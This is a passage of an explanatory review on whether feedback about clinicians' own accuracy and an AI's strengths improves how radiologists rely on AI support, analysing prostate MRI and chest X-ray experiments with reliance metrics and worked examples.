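# Does feedback on their own performance and on the AI's strengths help clinicians use AI support better?

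## What better use of AI support means and how feedback is supposed to produce it

AI support in medicine is software that gives a clinician a prediction, a marking or a recommendation on a case that the clinician still decides. A radiologist might see a box around a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray, or a yes-or-no prediction of cancer beside a scan. The mistakes radiologists and AI systems make only partly overlap, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field. Radiologists make mistakes because of fatigue, distraction or a lapse of perception. AI systems tend to fail when a case differs from the data they learned from, or when the answer depends on clinical context.

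If a clinician and an AI could each make up for the other's mistakes, the pair would perform better than either one alone. Often this doesn't happen, because clinicians reject advice that is right and follow advice that is wrong. One proposed remedy is to show each clinician how often she and the AI each make mistakes, and on which kinds of case each is stronger. This proposal rests on several separate claims, and testing it requires a definition of "better use" that distinguishes improvement from simply following the AI more often.

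### Deciding a case with a prediction on screen

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, built a fairly typical AI support screen for an experiment in which radiologists saw their own results beside the AI's. The radiologist sees three sequences of prostate MRI images on the left and the AI's yes-or-no prediction on the right. For positive cases, the software also marks the suspected lesion's location. She clicks a button for cancer or no cancer, moves a slider to record her confidence, and goes on to the next patient.

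A clinician may first make an unaided reading, then see the AI's prediction and have the chance to revise her answer. Or she may see the images and the prediction together and give a single answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, call these the two-step and one-step workflows. They compared the two with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Radiologists in the two-step workflow agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their answer when the AI's differed. So the order of events changes how much people follow AI support, even without feedback.

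Researchers usually score the resulting decisions with three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader calls positive.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader calls negative.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is coin-tossing and 1 is perfect.

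*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarizes a prostate MRI study with 61 readers and 360 examinations. With AI support, AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.916, sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8%, and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These averages over all cases don't show whether the readers gained by following the AI when it was right, resisting it when it was wrong, or both.

### The four combinations

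On a yes-or-no question, the clinician's unaided reading and the AI's prediction can combine in four ways.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician first right** | They agree on the right answer | Keeping her answer is correct self-reliance; switching is over-reliance |
| **Clinician first wrong** | Switching is correct AI reliance; keeping her answer is under-reliance | They agree on the wrong answer |

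Only the two cells where they disagree give the clinician a choice between two answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned those two cells into two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

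Here $\text{CA}_i$ is 1 if, on case $i$, the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if she then also ended on the right answer. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 if she was first right and the AI was wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ is 1 if she then kept her right answer. All four are 0 otherwise. RAIR is the share of her first answers that she corrected, counting only cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. RSR is the share of her first answers that she kept, counting only cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

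Neither rate can be calculated without the radiologist's unaided reading. If the prediction is on screen from the start, we don't know what she would have decided alone, so her agreement with a wrong prediction could be over-reliance or a mistake she would have made anyway. Data from routine practice have the same gap. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists reading scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones, but these percentages don't show how many of the agreements involved a change of mind.

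Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure these concepts. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, regardless of whether the person was right before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide only indirect evidence about clinicians.

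Every cell of the table also depends on the reference standard, the evidence that researchers take as the true answer, such as a biopsy result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), for example, over-reliance was 15.6% across 50 images under the original labels. It was 7.8% under an independent standard set by radiologists, counting only the 27 images they found unambiguous. Part of that drop comes from excluding the other 23 images. But among the 27, new labels on five images moved 101 decisions out of over-reliance and 51 into it, although the participants' decisions had not changed.

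### Following the AI more, and following it well

In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans. Unaided, she is right on 70, and the AI is right on 80. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 30. The AI is right on 20 of those and she is right on 10.

| | Switches when the AI is right (of 20) | Keeps her answer when the AI is wrong (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
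|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 9 | 40% | 90% | 77% |
| Follows the AI more often | 16 | 4 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Tells good advice from bad | 16 | 9 | 80% | 90% | 85% |

When she follows the AI more often, her RAIR doubles and her RSR falls by more than half. Her accuracy rises three percentage points, but only to the AI's own 80%, which she could have matched by accepting all of its advice without looking at a scan. If she instead distinguishes good advice from bad, she corrects just as many of her own mistakes and still rejects the AI's mistakes as often as before.

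Adding RAIR and RSR gives a quick check for which of these has happened. Someone who switched at the same rate $q$ whether the advice was right or wrong would have a RAIR of $q$ and an RSR of $1-q$, which add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 is a sign that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. In the group that saw only the advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These add up to barely more than 1, because participants switched about as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice, but it mostly reflects a tendency to keep their own answers whether or not the AI was right. In the group that also saw the influential words highlighted, RAIR was 38.9%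 and RSR was 69.5%, so participants were modestly better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain in RAIR was on the edge of statistical significance.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the two rates moved in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

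Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar split among 46 physicians. The physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with RAIR at 64.3% and RSR at 64.6%. Where a physician judged that at least one citation supported the AI's answer, RAIR was 76.9%, against 34.0% where none seemed to, but RSR was only 34.8%, against 92.0%. So when the AI was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up most of their right answers, which the overall figures don't show. The last two RSR figures rest on 23 and 25 decisions, and the grouping depends on the physicians' own judgements, so this is an association and its size is uncertain.

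### Complementary performance, and why trust is a different thing

The 85% in the invented example is complementary performance: the clinician with AI does better than the clinician alone and also better than the AI alone. If $P$ stands for accuracy or any similar score, the condition is

$$P_{\text{clinician with AI}} > \max(P_{\text{clinician}},\; P_{\text{AI}})$$

This standard is demanding, and AI support can be useful without meeting it. The 61 prostate readers improved with AI, but the AI alone outperformed them both with and without its help, according to Consultant360's *Multinational Study*, a trade summary of the same research. Some clinicians do meet the standard: in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists who graded biopsies with AI support had a higher median performance than the AI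 alone.

How much a clinician can improve their use of AI support depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could identify, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better on average than the clinician, and never follow it if it is worse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a related theorem, under which a rule that combines two judgements using only their overall accuracies generally can't outperform both.

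Feedback that tells the radiologist she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% gives her a reason to follow the AI more often in all cases, which takes her to 80%. To reach 85%, she needs some idea of which cases she is more likely than the AI to get right. That could come from a breakdown of the errors by type of case, or from her own sense of which of her readings are shaky, if that sense is accurate.

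Reliance is whether the final decision follows the AI's advice, a behaviour that anyone with the records can observe, whereas trust is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option, and a radiologist may trust a system in general but overrule it on a particular scan. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measurements of trust can't be used to tell whether people rely on AI appropriately. If clinicians report more (or better-founded) trust on a questionnaire after feedback, that is therefore weak evidence that their decisions improved.

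### What a clinician could learn, and from what

Feedback can mean several things, and the evidence for one doesn't automatically carry over to another.

**Performance feedback** is a summary of past results. For example, Chen and colleagues used a page of case counts and scores for the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the radiologist with AI. The summary may give only overall rates, or it may include an error profile, which shows how often a clinician or an AI system errs and on which kinds of case.

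**Outcome feedback** is the true answer to an individual case, given after the clinician has decided it. One example is a biopsy result returned to the radiologist who read the scan. Another is the feedback that Schemmer and colleagues gave on two practice reviews, before 16 main reviews without feedback. With outcome feedback, the clinician has to work out any pattern herself.

An **AI behaviour description** is a statement, a rule or a set of examples that shows where an AI system does well or badly. For example, *Gleason Grading* suggests that pathologists could benefit from knowing the system's limitations and whether it tends to grade tumours too high or too low. The paper also suggests that an initial training phase might have improved the results further, but it didn't test this.

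All of these differ from an explanation of a single prediction, such as a highlighted area on an X-ray, which is meant to show why the AI gave this output for this patient. An explanation gives the clinician something to look at in the current case but no track record, whereas performance feedback only indicates how likely the clinician or the AI is to be right, based on past cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gathers many experiments in which explanations failed to produce appropriate reliance on AI or made it worse. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, describes research in which physicians seemed prone to rely too much on AI that pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. These results are a reason for caution about feedback, although they don't test it.

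### The argument for feedback

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Clinicians hold wrong beliefs about how often, or on which cases, they or the AI err.
2. Someone can measure those errors well enough to report them.
3. Clinicians who receive the information change their beliefs.
4. The changed beliefs change decisions in the right cases, so that clinicians switch more often when the AI is right without also switching more often when it is wrong, or hold firm more often when it is wrong without also ignoring it when it is right.
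5. The change lasts. Retention, in this sense, means that the new behaviour is still there weeks or months after the feedback.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so a trial that finds no benefit doesn't show which one failed. The radiologists may already have had a fair idea of their own accuracy, the scores may have come from so few cases that they were mostly noise, or the radiologists may have believed the scores but had no way to apply them to the next scan. In the last case, the result would be evidence against the usefulness of overall scores but wouldn't test error profiles.

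The premises also apply differently to each kind of information. An AI behaviour description doesn't require measuring the clinician, but it does need enough cases of each type to establish where the AI is weak. Outcome feedback requires only that the clinician learn the true answer while they still remember the case, so it needs no summary statistics.

Outcome feedback could also raise a clinician's final accuracy without changing how she uses the AI's advice. A radiologist who keeps learning the true answers may simply become better at reading images on her own. Researchers can separate this effect from a change in reliance only if they record her unaided readings both before and after the feedback.

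## The direct test: radiologists shown their own results beside the AI's

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing this argument directly. Eight radiologists read prostate MRI scans with AI support, saw a page that compared their results with the AI's, and then read more scans. Their accuracy with AI support didn't improve after the feedback. This is a fair reason to doubt that a page of overall scores helps much on its own. But it is weak evidence about feedback in general, because the experiment was small, the workflow changed when the feedback was introduced, and the page lacked the information that could have helped most.

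### The two rounds

The radiologists had to decide whether each patient had clinically significant prostate cancer, meaning cancer serious enough to need further action. Chen and colleagues trained the AI themselves on 1,211 scans from a public collection. Biopsy results were the reference standard for every test scan. Four of the radiologists came from the United States, three from Turkey and one from Italy. Five rated their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert.

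In round 1, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of them from patients with cancer. For each scan, the radiologist gave an unaided answer, looked at the AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

Round 2 began at least 30 days later, so that memories of the scans could fade. Each radiologist first saw a page of their own results from round 1 and was asked a question about them. They then read 100 scans, 32 of them from patients with cancer, with the AI's prediction on screen from the start. Fifty of the scans came from round 1, and only those allow a comparison of each radiologist's decisions on the same scans before and after the feedback.

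In both rounds the radiologists worked from the same three image sequences as the AI and had little other information about the patient. In a clinic, a radiologist usually has more information about the patient than the software is given, and that is one of the main things she could add to its prediction.

### What the feedback page showed

Chen and colleagues reproduce one radiologist's page. It contained:

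- the number of scans she had completed (75) and the number on which she had disagreed with the AI (8);
- the number of answers she had changed after seeing the AI's (6), split into changes that corrected a mistake (4) and changes that introduced one (2);
- accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for her answers before seeing the AI, for her answers after seeing it, and for the AI alone, with a short explanation of sensitivity and specificity.

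The radiologist's accuracy was 66.67% before seeing the AI and 69.33% after, and the AI's was also 69.33%. The attention check asked for her accuracy after seeing the AI, with three numbers to choose from. She could pass by finding the right line on the page, so a correct answer is evidence that she looked at it but little evidence that she changed her mind about the AI.

The page did not break down performance by type of lesion, location in the prostate or any other feature of a scan, so it did not show which kinds of scans the radiologists or the AI tended to get wrong.

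The feedback also left out the most common mistake, which was keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. It did show each radiologist how often she had changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper's counts for all eight radiologists add up to 8 mistakes of over-reliance and 80 of under-reliance.

The results of one radiologist, labelled P8, show how this could mislead. She disagreed with the AI 23 times and switched to its answer twice, once rightly and once wrongly. Her page would have shown one correction, one new mistake, and an accuracy of 65.3% both with and without the AI, so the AI would have seemed to make no difference. But 12 of the 21 answers she kept when she disagreed with the AI were wrong. She could have worked this out from the scores and the number of disagreements, but only with some algebra.

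The scores also gave some radiologists much more reason to follow the AI than they gave others. The radiologists' unaided accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 69.3%, compared with 69.3% for the AI (percentages calculated from the paper's counts). Four of the eight radiologists were within three scans of the AI's total, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Round 1: how well the radiologists used the AI

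AI support helped in round 1, but the radiologists ended up only about halfway between their unaided accuracy and the AI's.

| Round 1, 75 scans | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists unaided | 63.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| Radiologists with AI | 66.2% | 80.4% | 59.9% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 82.6% | 63.5% |

The gain in accuracy from AI support was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the remaining gap between the radiologists and the AI was not (p = 0.103). Chen and colleagues also report AUROC, but it adds nothing here because their figure of 0.674 for the unaided radiologists is just the average of sensitivity and specificity, as AUROC always is when calculated from yes-or-no answers. It isn't comparable with the 0.882 for unaided readers in the 61-reader prostate study, which can't have come from yes-or-no answers because the average of sensitivity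 and specificity there would be about 0.71.

The paper doesn't report RAIR or RSR, but its counts are enough to calculate both. Eight radiologists each read 75 scans, for a total of 600 readings. In 181 of these, the radiologist's unaided answer differed from the AI's.

| | AI right (109) | AI wrong (72) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 8 |
| Radiologist kept her own answer | 80 | 64 |

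$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{29}{109} \approx 27\% \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{64}{72} \approx 89\%$$

These add up to about 1.15, so the radiologists had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. They switched in 27% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 11% of those where it was wrong. But they switched so rarely that this ability barely helped them. If they had followed the AI every time, their accuracy would have matched its 69.3%. It could have reached at most 81.3%, if they had picked the right side in every disagreement and erred only where both they and the AI were wrong, but nobody could do that in practice.

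The same counts also give a rough error profile, which the feedback page lacked. The disagreements fall into two groups, depending on whether the radiologist or the AI called the scan positive.

| Unaided answer and AI's prediction | Readings | AI right | Radiologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: cancer. AI: no cancer | 101 | 82 (81%) | 22 (22%) |
| Radiologist: no cancer. AI: cancer | 80 | 27 (34%) | 15 (19%) |

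The AI was usually right when it cleared a scan that the radiologist found suspicious, and usually wrong when it flagged one she thought was clear. Yet the radiologists switched to its answer at nearly the same rate in both situations. Of their 80 under-reliance errors, 63 were false alarms they kept after the AI had cleared the scan.

If a scan had counted as cancer only when both the radiologist and the AI called it cancer, the radiologists' accuracy would have averaged 73.7%. That is better than the AI alone, so it would count as complementary performance. *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (Chen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that reanalyses the experiment, finds that the same rule maximizes accuracy on the 50 shared scans. In both calculations, the rule was derived from and scored on the same scans, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

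Compared with unaided reading, the rule would also miss 19 more cancers while avoiding 82 false alarms, lowering sensitivity from 78.3% to 67.9%. That makes it worse than unaided reading for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues note that radiologists tend to be cautious and to send suspicious cases for biopsy. Some of what looks like under-reliance when all mistakes count equally may therefore be deliberate, and a page of accuracy scores gives radiologists no good reason to change it.

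### Round 2: after the feedback

On the 50 shared scans, the radiologists did about as well after the feedback as before it.

| The 50 shared scans | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists unaided, round 1 | 62.5% | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, before feedback | 65.7% | 85.9% | 56.2% |
| Radiologists with AI, after feedback | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | 58.8% |

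The drop of one percentage point means four fewer correct answers in 400 readings. Chen and colleagues report that no metric changed significantly, but they give no p-values for this comparison.

Radiologists' accuracy with AI rose from 66.2% in round 1 to 69.6% over all 100 scans of round 2. The AI's own accuracy rose more, from 69.3% to 76.0%, because it did much better on the new scans. By calculation, it was right on 82% of those and 70% of the shared ones. The radiologists therefore trailed the AI by about six percentage points in round 2, up from about three in round 1. Chen's dissertation reports p = 0.125 for the rise in the radiologists' accuracy, after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a significant rise would have been weak evidence about the effect of feedback, because the two figures come from different sets of scans.

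#### Did they follow the AI more?

The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 75.5% of readings in round 1 and 78.4% in round 2. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback and the new workflow made radiologists somewhat more inclined to agree with the AI. The evidence for that is thin, because the AI was right more often in round 2, so competent readers would have agreed with it more often anyway. The difference could also be due to chance. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a z-score of about 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96, even if all 1,400 readings are treated as independent.

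In round 2, the radiologists were right in 496 of the 627 readings (79.1%) where their answer matched the AI's, and in 61 of the 173 (35.3%) where it didn't. The paper's text gives the first figure as 87.3%, which must be an error because it fits neither the paper's own counts nor the overall accuracy of 69.6%.

Those 173 readings show the same pattern as in round 1. In 101 of them, the radiologist called cancer where the AI didn't, and was right in only 15. In the other 72, the radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had flagged, and was right in 46. Radiologists called cancer against the AI in 13% of all readings in each round. So their most common error when they disagreed with the AI persisted after the feedback, which isn't surprising, since nothing in the feedback pointed it out.

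Chen's dissertation appears to offer stronger evidence of a change. For the shared scans on which a radiologist and the AI disagreed, it calculates how often her final answer matched the AI's. The last column below shows the share that would have maximized accuracy for a decision-maker who sees only the two answers and knows how reliable each combination is.

| Radiologist | Followed the AI, before feedback | Followed the AI, after feedback | Best share |
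|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7% | 36% | 50% |
| P2 | 12% | 41% | 53% |
| P3 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| P4 | 19% | 50% | 44% |
| P5 | 13% | 56% | 63% |
| P6 | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| P7 | 21% | 50% | 71% |
| P8 | 6% | 50% | 44% |

The share rose for seven of the eight, often severalfold. Chen concludes that the radiologists relied on the AI more, but that their decisions didn't improve because they didn't follow it in the right cases.

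A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that radiologists may read the same scan differently from one round to the next. Nobody recorded unaided readings in round 2, so the dissertation presumably identifies disagreements from the unaided readings in round 1. If a radiologist had cleared a scan in round 1 and the AI had flagged it, she could only repeat her old answer or give the AI's in round 2. If she changed her reading a month later for reasons unrelated to the AI, the calculation would still count her as following it. Such changes are likely, because radiologists often disagree with each other about prostate MRI.

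Two details fit this explanation. After the feedback, all eight radiologists' shares were between 36% and 57%, whatever their pages had shown. P6's share also tripled, although her feedback gave her no reason to follow the AI more. In round 1, she had been exactly as accurate as the AI when unaided and slightly less accurate with its help (68.0%). Rereading, or having the AI's prediction on screen from the start, could explain her change more easily than the feedback could.

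#### Confidence, speed and opinions of the AI

On the shared scans, the radiologists' average confidence was 3.34 out of 5 when they read unaided and 3.43 in round 2, a small but statistically significant rise. Their median time per scan was 123 seconds unaided and 116 seconds in round 2, but this difference wasn't significant. Round 2 was quicker than the two-step process in round 1, where reading a scan and then reconsidering it with the AI took 145 seconds. However, the radiologists were no more accurate in round 2 than they had been with AI in round 1.

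The exit surveys suggest that the feedback didn't raise the radiologists' opinion of the AI. Average trust fell from 3 out of 5 after round 1 to 2.5 after round 2, and the average rating of its accuracy fell from 2.4 to 2.1, even though seven of the eight had seen that the AI scored higher than they did unaided. They had also learned that it was wrong on about three scans in ten, and had since seen it make mistakes among another 100 scans. Either could have lowered their ratings. The half-point fall in trust amounts to only four points across all eight radiologists. The second survey also asked about the feedback itself, but the paper's summary omits those answers.

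The written comments are more informative, because they show that the radiologists already had ideas about where the AI was weak. They mentioned lesions in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate), and one or more thought that humans did better on poor-quality scans. A breakdown by zone and image quality could have confirmed or corrected these ideas. The radiologists also complained that the AI was too sensitive in areas without cancer. In round 1 it raised false alarms on 19 of the 52 cancer-free scans, but the radiologists reading unaided did so on an average of about 23. The page did include this comparison, as the two specificity scores.

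#### Pooling the radiologists' answers

The result that Chen and colleagues call promising comes from a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers on each scan, with their stated confidence used to break ties. It has little to do with feedback. In round 1 the vote was right on 73.3% of scans, against 69.3% for the AI alone (p = 0.046). That is complementary performance by the group, but the margin is three scans (55 against 52). In round 2 the vote scored 75.0% and the AI 76.0%, so the advantage didn't recur. On the shared scans the vote was right on 72.0% before the feedback and 70.0% after it.

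A hospital could hardly assign eight radiologists to every scan, but their vote did beat the average individual in every comparison. Some of the radiologists' mistakes must therefore have been ones the others didn't share, and an error profile could help with those only if they followed a pattern.

### How far the result counts against feedback

The biggest weakness is that no group of radiologists went through round 2 without feedback. Round 2 differed from round 1 in at least three ways: the radiologists had seen their scores, they now saw the AI's prediction first, and they had more practice with the AI. Any of these could have changed their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who received no feedback agreed with an AI more often when they saw its predictions from the start. The feedback may have helped while the new workflow did equal harm, or neither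 may have had any effect. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, so the paper's statement that feedback "did not significantly improve" performance describes the combined effect of all the changes.

The new workflow also removed the unaided reading, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for round 2 and compared with round 1. If one rose and the other fell, accuracy could stay unchanged. The experiment therefore can't test the fourth premise of the argument for feedback, that changed beliefs change decisions in the right cases, even though it seems to.

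The experiment could also easily have missed a useful benefit from feedback because of its size. On the shared scans, Chen and colleagues report p = 0.157 for the difference of about two points between the unaided readings of round 1 and the AI-assisted readings of round 2. This implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the comparison of AI-assisted accuracy before and after feedback has a similar error, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three. A three-point gain would be about as large as the 3.2 points that AI support itself added on the same scans.

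Even this range is probably too narrow. The statistical tests treat the results on the shared scans as 400 independent observations, although they come from only eight radiologists reading scans from 50 patients. If one radiologist misreads a scan, the others are likely to misread it too, and a cautious radiologist is cautious on every scan.

The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect a difference in one direction only, and weaker evidence in that direction counted as significant. This weakens some of the paper's positive findings. With an ordinary two-tailed test, the p-value for the majority vote in round 1 would double to about 0.09. The one-tailed tests can't explain why feedback showed no benefit, since they make an improvement easier to detect.

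The feedback page could never have produced a large improvement, because it mainly showed most of the radiologists that the AI was somewhat more accurate than they were. A radiologist who then followed the AI every time would have scored 70.0% on the shared scans, 4.3 points more than the group scored before the feedback. An experiment of this size would have a fair chance of failing to detect even that improvement. Separate results for the AI's positive and negative predictions, which were available from the round 1 data, could have helped a radiologist score higher still.

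We also learn little from the experiment about what the radiologists believed. Nobody asked them to estimate their own accuracy or the AI's before they saw the page, so we don't know whether the scores surprised them. We also don't know whether they believed the scores, since the attention check tested only whether they could find a number. If they already had a rough idea of how they compared with the AI, the feedback had little to correct.

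Finally, each radiologist saw the page once, immediately before reading the scans the researchers used to measure its effect. Feedback should be freshest then, so the lack of a visible benefit is mildly discouraging. But the study had no third round, and no radiologist received a second report after trying to act on the first, so retention and the effect of repeated feedback remain untested in this setting.

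## Whether clinicians misjudge themselves and the AI

The prostate MRI experiment did not establish whether the radiologists had any wrong beliefs for the feedback to correct. A much larger experiment with chest X-rays is fairly good evidence that radiologists give an AI's predictions the wrong weight. They make two errors that partly cancel out, so feedback that corrects only one of them could make their judgement worse. There is weaker evidence that clinicians misjudge their own accuracy and use AI support less well as a result, and much of it comes from studies of people who aren't clinicians.

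### Chest X-rays with and without AI support

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

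Depending on the experimental condition, she saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

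Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Because these 68 radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, the researchers could estimate how its predictions changed their judgements.

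Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference standard. They counted a finding as present if that average was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with experts.

By that standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists had something to gain from AI support. Yet seeing the AI's predictions didn't significantly change their average error, the distance between the probability they stated and the reference standard. Their probabilities did move closer to the AI's predictions, with the average gap shrinking by 18.3%. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so radiologists have useful information that the AI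 lacks.

The average is flat because gains and losses roughly balance. AI support helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but did harm when its prediction was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. On average, a radiologist who weighed the predictions correctly would do at least as well with them as without them, so the harm suggests that these radiologists weighed them wrongly.

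### Two errors in weighing the AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' judgements with a model that uses odds: the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s^A,s^H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s^A,s^H)} = b\cdot\log\frac{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=1,\tilde s)}{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=0,\tilde s)} + d\cdot\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s^H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s^H)}$$

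Here $\omega$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, $s^A$ is the AI's prediction, and $s^H$ is the radiologist's own evidence. The left side is the odds she states after seeing both. Her own probabilities are written $p$ and the correct ones $\pi$. On the right, the first term is the AI's evidence, which she weights by $b$, and the second is her unaided reading, which she weights by $d$. The symbol $\tilde s$ is whatever she takes into account when judging how much the AI's prediction adds. If she weighs everything correctly, $b$ and $d$ are both 1 and $\tilde s$ is her own evidence, so she counts only what the AI adds to it.

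One error is to underweight the AI, meaning that $b$ is smaller than $d$. In the best-fitting model, $b$ is 0.26 and $d$ is 0.88. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4 ($4^{0.26}$).

The other error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, which corresponds to leaving $\tilde s$ empty. The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so a shadow that makes her suspicious has probably raised the AI's prediction too. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

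Underweighting the AI is fairly harmless on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who makes only this error changes too few decisions, but every decision she changes because of the AI is one she should have changed. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her own information and the AI's may revise her estimate in the wrong direction, however much weight she gives the AI.

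For example, the two main findings were present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% for either one is, taken alone, evidence that it is present. But a radiologist who has already seen something suspicious on the same X-ray might have expected a higher prediction, in which case 30% should lower her estimate. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

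Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would distort the AI's evidence. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way and isn't exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Evidence points the right way but is exaggerated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
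| Evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

AI support reduced errors only where ignoring the overlap did little harm, which fits the model well. The model also fitted better than two alternatives in which radiologists allow for the overlap. The estimated weight on the AI was well below 1 in all three models, so the conclusion that radiologists underweight it doesn't depend on which model is right.

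The conclusion about overlap depends more on assumptions, including that the probabilities a radiologist stated without the AI capture everything her evidence shares with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this part of their analysis. The estimates describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied a lot, and 48% of them improved with AI support.

### How correcting one error can backfire

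An invented example shows how the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's own evidence multiplies the odds by 3, which brings them to 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4 on its own, but by only 2 once her evidence is counted. The correct odds are therefore 6 to 9, or 40%.

| How she treats the AI's prediction | Multiplies the odds by | Her final estimate |
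|---|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap, full weight (correct) | 2 | 40% |
| Ignores the overlap, half weight | √4 = 2 | 40% |
| Ignores the overlap, full weight | 4 | 57% |
| Allows for the overlap, half weight | √2 ≈ 1.4 | 32% |

A radiologist who makes both errors gets the right answer by luck, and correcting only one of them makes her less accurate. If feedback persuades her to give the AI full weight but she doesn't learn about the overlap, her estimate rises to 57%. If she learns about the overlap but still gives the AI half weight, her estimate falls to 32%.

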